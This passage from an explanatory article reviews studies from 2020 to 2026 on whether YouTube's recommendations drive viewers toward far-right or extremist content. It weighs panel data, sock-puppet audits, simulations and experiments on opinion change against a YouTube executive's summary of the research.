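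The researchers found less support for the idea of escalation. By the end of the study, recommended videos were on the whole no more conspiratorial than the videos they followed. Watching one conspiracy video made another likely to be recommended, though this tendency weakened after the changes. The recommendations therefore repeated conspiracy content more than they escalated it. People with a long history of watching such videos may have had a different experience, which the study could not record because it used a program without an account.

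### What 309,813 Americans watched

None of these researchers knew what people had watched. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used desktop browsing records from January 2016 to December 2019 for 309,813 Americans in a panel run by the research company Nielsen. The panel opened YouTube videos 21 million times. Hosseinmardi and colleagues labelled 974 political channels, drawing on the categories of the two earlier teams, and noted which page each person had visited just before a video.

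| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Left videos | Centre videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site outside YouTube | 41.3% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube's homepage | 7.9% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| A channel or user page | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Search, on or off YouTube | 6.4% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Other | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Far-right viewing depended on recommendations no more than mainstream left-wing viewing did, which counts against the idea that the software especially favoured the far right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues added that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. But those other sources include the homepage, which YouTube fills largely with personalized recommendations. If homepage visits are counted together with visits from a previous video, about 44 percent of far-right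 views could have come from recommendations.

Even this upper limit is uncertain. Some people keep several tabs open, and the researchers acknowledged that a video they had traced to an outside site might have come from a recommendation in another tab. But people can also go from one video to another through a playlist or a link in the description, without following a recommendation.

The researchers also used the panel to test directly whether recommendations lead viewers down a rabbit hole within a single sitting. They divided each person's viewing into sessions, which ended after a gap of an hour or less. If recommendations pull people towards the extreme, far-right videos should cluster near the end of long sessions. In sessions of 20 videos or more, these videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of political videos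 of every kind.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that someone can start out watching the news and become an extremist within a few hours. It is weaker evidence against gradual radicalization, because four in five sessions consisted of a single video, and Cain's conversion took about two years.

To study longer periods, Hosseinmardi and colleagues grouped people by the kind of political channel they mostly watched each month and recorded who changed groups. In a typical month, about 2 percent of the "anti-woke" group, whose channels largely overlap with the Intellectual Dark Web, moved to the far right, while 6 percent of the far-right group went the other way. The researchers took this as evidence that anti-woke channels were not a gateway to the far right. But the groups differ in size, and if the anti-woke group were three times as large as the far-right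 group, equal numbers of people would be moving in each direction.

Far-right videos grew from 0.17 percent of all the panel's watch time in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, a rise of about three quarters, compared with somewhat more than a third for news as a whole. The number of people who mainly watched the far right did not grow with it. They were about 0.05 percent of users, and slightly fewer after a peak in late 2016, so a small audience was watching more. By the end of the period, members of the far-right and anti-woke groups typically watched up to twice as much political video per month as those in the left, centre and right groups. This was at least a reason for YouTube to publish figures on how engaging borderline videos are, although "far-right" and "borderline" are different categories and devoted fans of any subject watch a lot of it.

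The researchers gave most weight to what people did outside YouTube. Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they were interested in such material before they found it on YouTube. That may often be true, but the correlation doesn't show whether the interest or the YouTube viewing came first, because people whom YouTube had converted would presumably start visiting those sites too.

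Three of the panel's four years came before the 2019 demotion, so unlike the mid-2019 snapshots, the panel covers the period the critics were describing. Its main weakness is that it shows which videos people opened but not which ones YouTube recommended, so it can't show how often people turned down a far-right recommendation. The panel also left out phones, and about a fifth of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up, some because YouTube had closed the channels for breaking its rules. The researchers used a classifier to estimate which of the missing videos had been political. They said that their evidence could not rule out recommendations as a cause of traffic to far-right videos.

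### Was Goodrow's summary fair?

After mentioning "recent published papers", Goodrow claimed that viewing of news and politics on YouTube reflects "personal preferences that can be seen across their online habits". This claim is close to the abstract of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study, published in PNAS in 2021. If that was his source, he chose the strongest study of actual viewing then available, and his summary was broadly accurate. He also said that research was continuing.

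But Goodrow concluded that there was no systematic steering, when the researchers had only found no evidence of it, in data that could not show the recommendations. He also left out the growth in far-right watch time. The abstract of an earlier version, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, had described a "small but growing" far-right echo chamber that raised "real concerns", though it also found no evidence that recommendations had caused it.

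His use of the plural is harder to defend. For *Systematic review* (2022), Yesilada and Lewandowsky searched in November and December 2020 for studies of YouTube's recommendations and harmful content, so Goodrow could have known of nearly all of them. Of the 23 studies they found, 14 implicated the recommendation system, seven had mixed results and two (Hosseinmardi's, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's) did not implicate it.

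A count like this gives every study equal weight, and only four of the 23 accounted for personalization. Some were about vaccines or videos unsuitable for children. Of the nine that Yesilada and Lewandowsky classed as dealing with extremist or radicalizing content, six implicated the system, one was mixed and two did not, so the balance hardly changes if we count only those. But the reviewers' test was easier to meet than Goodrow's. A study could implicate YouTube by showing that one extremist video led to recommendations for another, even if nobody had been led there from something harmless. Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate those two findings.

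Some of the contrary evidence was recent and accounted for personalization. Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, ran an experiment on YouTube, Reddit and the social network Gab. Of the three, only YouTube amplified extreme content after an account had interacted with far-right material.

Goodrow's summary was thus fair, if overconfident, about one good study but misleading about the field as a whole. He could accurately have written that the best viewing data showed no general drift towards extreme videos, but he would also have had to add that most published studies had found YouTube recommending more extreme videos to people who were already watching them.

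## Studies of real viewers and controlled experiments (2022 to 2026)

The large studies that Goodrow could have cited in 2021 recorded either what people watched or what YouTube recommended, but not both for the same people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022). They recruited 1,181 Americans through the polling company YouGov, surveyed them, and had them install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited. The extension also saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations beside the video and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. Data collection ran from late July to December 2020, with a median of 133 days per person.

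The researchers used earlier lists to label two kinds of channel. The hosts of the 322 "alternative" channels try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalized. Joe Rogan's channel is the most prominent of these. The 290 "extremist" channels include those of the white supremacist David Duke and Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help videos had first drawn in Caleb Cain.

### A small audience of subscribers

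Over the whole period, 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. But 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 percent, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for the same share of time on extremist channels. Participants who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 percent of video views on alternative channels and 85 percent on extremist channels.

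Many participants had answered questions in 2018 about racial resentment and "hostile sexism", such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Hostile sexism better predicted what they watched two years later. In the statistical model, an otherwise typical person with the lowest hostile sexism score would spend 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels, and one with the highest score would spend 383 minutes.

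Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, which earlier writers had rarely defined. They applied four conditions, one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
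| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Three percent of participants reached an alternative or extremist video through a recommendation without already following that kind of channel. For extremist channels alone, the figure was 1 percent.

This definition favours YouTube's critics in that a single step from a cooking video to Joe Rogan counts as a rabbit hole. But if someone follows a recommendation to a Molyneux video, subscribes, and watches 200 more, only the first visit counts. The 0.01 percent therefore measures how often recommendations introduce people to these channels, and leaves out everything they watch after subscribing. YouTube also keeps recommending alternative videos to people who have subscribed to an alternative channel, and they received 53 percent of all such recommendations.

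The researchers call their figures a lower bound. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers, so it missed viewing on phones, and heavy viewers of fringe videos are hard to recruit. The people most open to such recommendations may also have followed them years earlier and subscribed by 2020, in which case they could not count as new cases. Even 3 percent of American adults is nearly 8 million people, although most of them probably saw very little. People who watched alternative videos but subscribed to no such channel averaged 12 seconds a week.

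The link with resentment has a similar weakness. The survey came before the viewing, but this does not prove that resentful people sought the videos out, because YouTube had been recommending videos for years before 2018 and may have helped to make some of these people resentful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their data cannot show how the system behaved before the changes of 2019.

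### Following every recommendation

Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* (2022) describes an experiment that studied the software by taking away the viewer's choice. In autumn 2020, Megan Brown's team gave 527 YouTube users a starting video and told them always to click the recommendation in a fixed position, such as the third, for 20 steps. On average, the recommendations, which drew on each person's own history, did not become more extreme. Fourteen people, also about 3 percent, ended up with recommendations that were both narrow in range and more partisan than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study. The match with Chen's figure is a coincidence, because Chen's participants chose what to click.

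*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate viewers. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece, and then followed the "Up next" recommendation for 20 steps. To score a video, the researchers counted the well-known right-wing accounts (R) and left-wing accounts (L) followed by the Twitter users who had shared it. The video's slant is (R − L) / (R + L), which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

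YouTube clearly catered to each sock puppet's politics. The first video on the homepage was very left for 58 percent of the very-left sock puppets and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. There was much less sign of escalation. Among the very-right videos that very-right sock puppets watched, the average slant went from +0.77 to +0.79 over the 20 steps, and on the left it went from −0.75 to −0.79. In an earlier version, from 2022, the team reported slightly larger shifts and concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, they found no "meaningful increases" in extremity.

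They did find that very-right sock puppets encountered 37 percent more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at its randomly chosen start. But the increase was 70 percent after a single step and shrank as the trail went on, so most of it came from YouTube recognising the sock puppet's politics at once. The slant score also measures partisanship rather than extremism, so an ordinary campaign speech that only Republicans share would score close to +1.

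The better evidence for the critics concerns 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had placed in categories such as "QAnon" and "white identitarian", though the list also included socialists and religious conservatives. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined. None of the channels had been used to train the sock puppets, and even centrist sock puppets encountered more of them as they followed recommendations. About 36 percent of all sock puppets encountered at least one. This is consistent with the low share at each step, because a 2 percent chance repeated 20 times comes to about a third.

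Haroon's and Brown's teams both found that YouTube leaned somewhat to the right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), an experiment with 360 bots, each with its own account, found the opposite. The direction of any partisan bias is therefore unsettled, and YouTube could lean either way without radicalizing anyone.

Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, audited what YouTube recommends when it has no information about the viewer. They ran more than 12,000 sessions during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each session began in a fresh browser with a random video from YouTube's French news section, and autoplay chose the next four. Among the recommended videos from politicians whom the team could place between left and right, about 99 percent came from the far left or the far right.

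The imbalance was there at the first step and grew only slightly afterwards, so the sessions did not escalate. This makes the finding weaker support for Tufekci than it appears. The imbalance may also reflect who was making videos. The researchers labelled only politicians' own channels, and among the thousand most recommended sources they found just two from the centre. A centrist who appeared mainly on television news would count as television. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of the recommendation system from the supply of videos. Their "far left" category includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate, so it is very different from Chen's extremist channels.

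### The amplification paradox

Unlike real viewers, sock puppets click on whatever the system offers. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) showed how this difference could reconcile the audits with the records of real viewers. They simulated 600 users and 600 items in five topics, from far left to far right. Each user placed a fixed value, or "utility", on each item. Centrist items appealed to many users, while far-right items appealed only to users at that end of the spectrum. The simulated system used collaborative filtering, recommending 20 items at a time based on what the ten most similar users had consumed.

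Users who clicked at random drifted towards the extremes. For someone who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users instead chose items in proportion to their utility, those who started in the centre rarely received or picked extreme items. The system kept learning from their choices which users they resembled.

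The researchers measured amplification against what each user would choose from the entire catalogue without recommendations. If a topic accounts for 25 percent of a user's total utility but makes up 50 percent of what they consume, the system has amplified it. By this measure the simulated system reduced consumption of extreme items on average, even though it led random clickers towards them. The same would happen with any niche subject, and the researchers give Japanese carpentry as an example.

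So Haroon's audit and Chen's records can both be right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the simulation to an "existence proof". It shows that a simple explanation is possible, but doesn't prove that this is what happens on YouTube. Tufekci had argued that viewers come to want stronger material, but the simulation rules that out by assuming that tastes never change.

### Bots that copied real viewers

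In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, whose earlier study used Nielsen's browsing panel, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from viewers' own choices on YouTube itself. They took 125 viewing histories from a newer Nielsen panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right channels and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist ones.

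For each history, four bots with YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that the system had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top "Up next" video, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

The real person's path was more partisan than the bots' paths. In the researchers' regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 points for the "Up next" bot, 0.016 for the sidebar bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot. These gaps are modest on a scale where zero is neutral and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. The gaps were close to zero for centrist viewers and widened with the number of far-right videos a person had already watched. The bots' recommendations did not become more extreme over the 60 steps. The results were similar when the accounts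 with the most far-right viewing also subscribed to their favourite channels.

In a further experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist would watch. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they faded more slowly if the far-right history was longer. Someone trying to stop watching such videos would therefore keep seeing some of them when they opened the site.

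This is strong evidence that YouTube's system did not, on its own, push far-right viewers further to the right in early 2023, when the bots ran. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also call the gap between the two paths the user's "preference". But the real people built their histories while YouTube was recommending videos to them. A person who always picks the most partisan of 20 recommendations will end up with a more partisan history than a bot that picks at random, even if every video came from a recommendation. The experiment compares choosing among recommendations with following them blindly, so it cannot show what the same people would have watched without any. YouTube's earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped their preferences in 2021.

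The study also had practical limits. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, the viewing histories came only from computers, and the researchers scored whole channels instead of individual videos. They say their findings apply only to the period after 2019.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs, which none of the experiments above did. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports their four randomized experiments with 8,883 recruits. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For half of them, three of the four recommendations took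 the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again straight afterwards.

The results are direct evidence that recommendations affect what people watch. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals who got slanted ones chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives who got slanted ones chose a share 12 points lower. Much of this change would be expected even if people chose at random from the videos recommended to them.

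Opinions hardly moved. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and slanted recommendations had a detectable effect in only one of the three experiments, the one on the minimum wage. There, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. A group would shift by 0.05 if one person in five moved one step on every five-point question. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably did not miss a large one.

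The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating sequence had no detectable extra effect on their opinions. The researchers also analysed transcripts of the videos YouTube actually recommended and found that, unlike in the escalating sequence, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

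The average session lasted 23 minutes, while Cain watched for years. A shift too small to detect in one session could add up over hundreds or fade by the next morning, and the experiments can't show which. They also can't rule out a strong effect on a few susceptible people, the group that Chen's results suggest studying. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, and instead tested familiar policy disputes on which many people had already made up their minds. The recommendations also weren't based on anyone's viewing history.

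### People whose views became more extreme

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) followed people for much longer in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories for the time between. The survey covered attitudes much closer to radicalization than an opinion on the minimum wage. It asked, for instance, whether people would support an organization that fought for their beliefs about abortion even if it sometimes broke the law or turned to violence.

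The researchers compared 52 people whose answers had become markedly more extreme with 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. They used word lists to score the titles and transcripts of the videos each group had watched. In the videos the first group watched, language expressing anger was 6.8 percent more common and language expressing grievance was 13 percent more common, but the measure of language about out-groups was 5.8 percent lower.

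These differences may be less certain than they look. The researchers drew videos thousands of times from the histories of the same 52 people and treated the draws as separate observations, which makes a chance difference between two groups look statistically significant. They also classified each person by the larger of the changes on two issues, so careless answers to one set of questions may have determined how some of the 52 were classified.

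Even if the differences are real, they do not isolate the effect of YouTube's recommendations. The histories show which videos people watched, but not what YouTube recommended or how people reached the videos. Nobody assigned the videos at random, so people who were already growing angrier may have looked for angrier videos, and something on another site or in the news may have changed both their views and what they watched. The channels that the 52 people watched most intensively were well known, and most were news channels, including CNN, Fox, MSNBC and Ben Shapiro's show.

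Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what these channels produced came before changes in what people watched. For anger, each helped predict the other about three days ahead, which suggests a feedback loop between video makers and their audience. But a war or a court ruling could produce the same pattern if channels and viewers reacted to it at slightly different speeds, and the researchers say their test does not establish causes. The viewing also did not escalate over the year in which the 52 became more extreme. The anger and grievance in the videos they watched declined, while anger rose in the videos watched by people whose views stayed the same.
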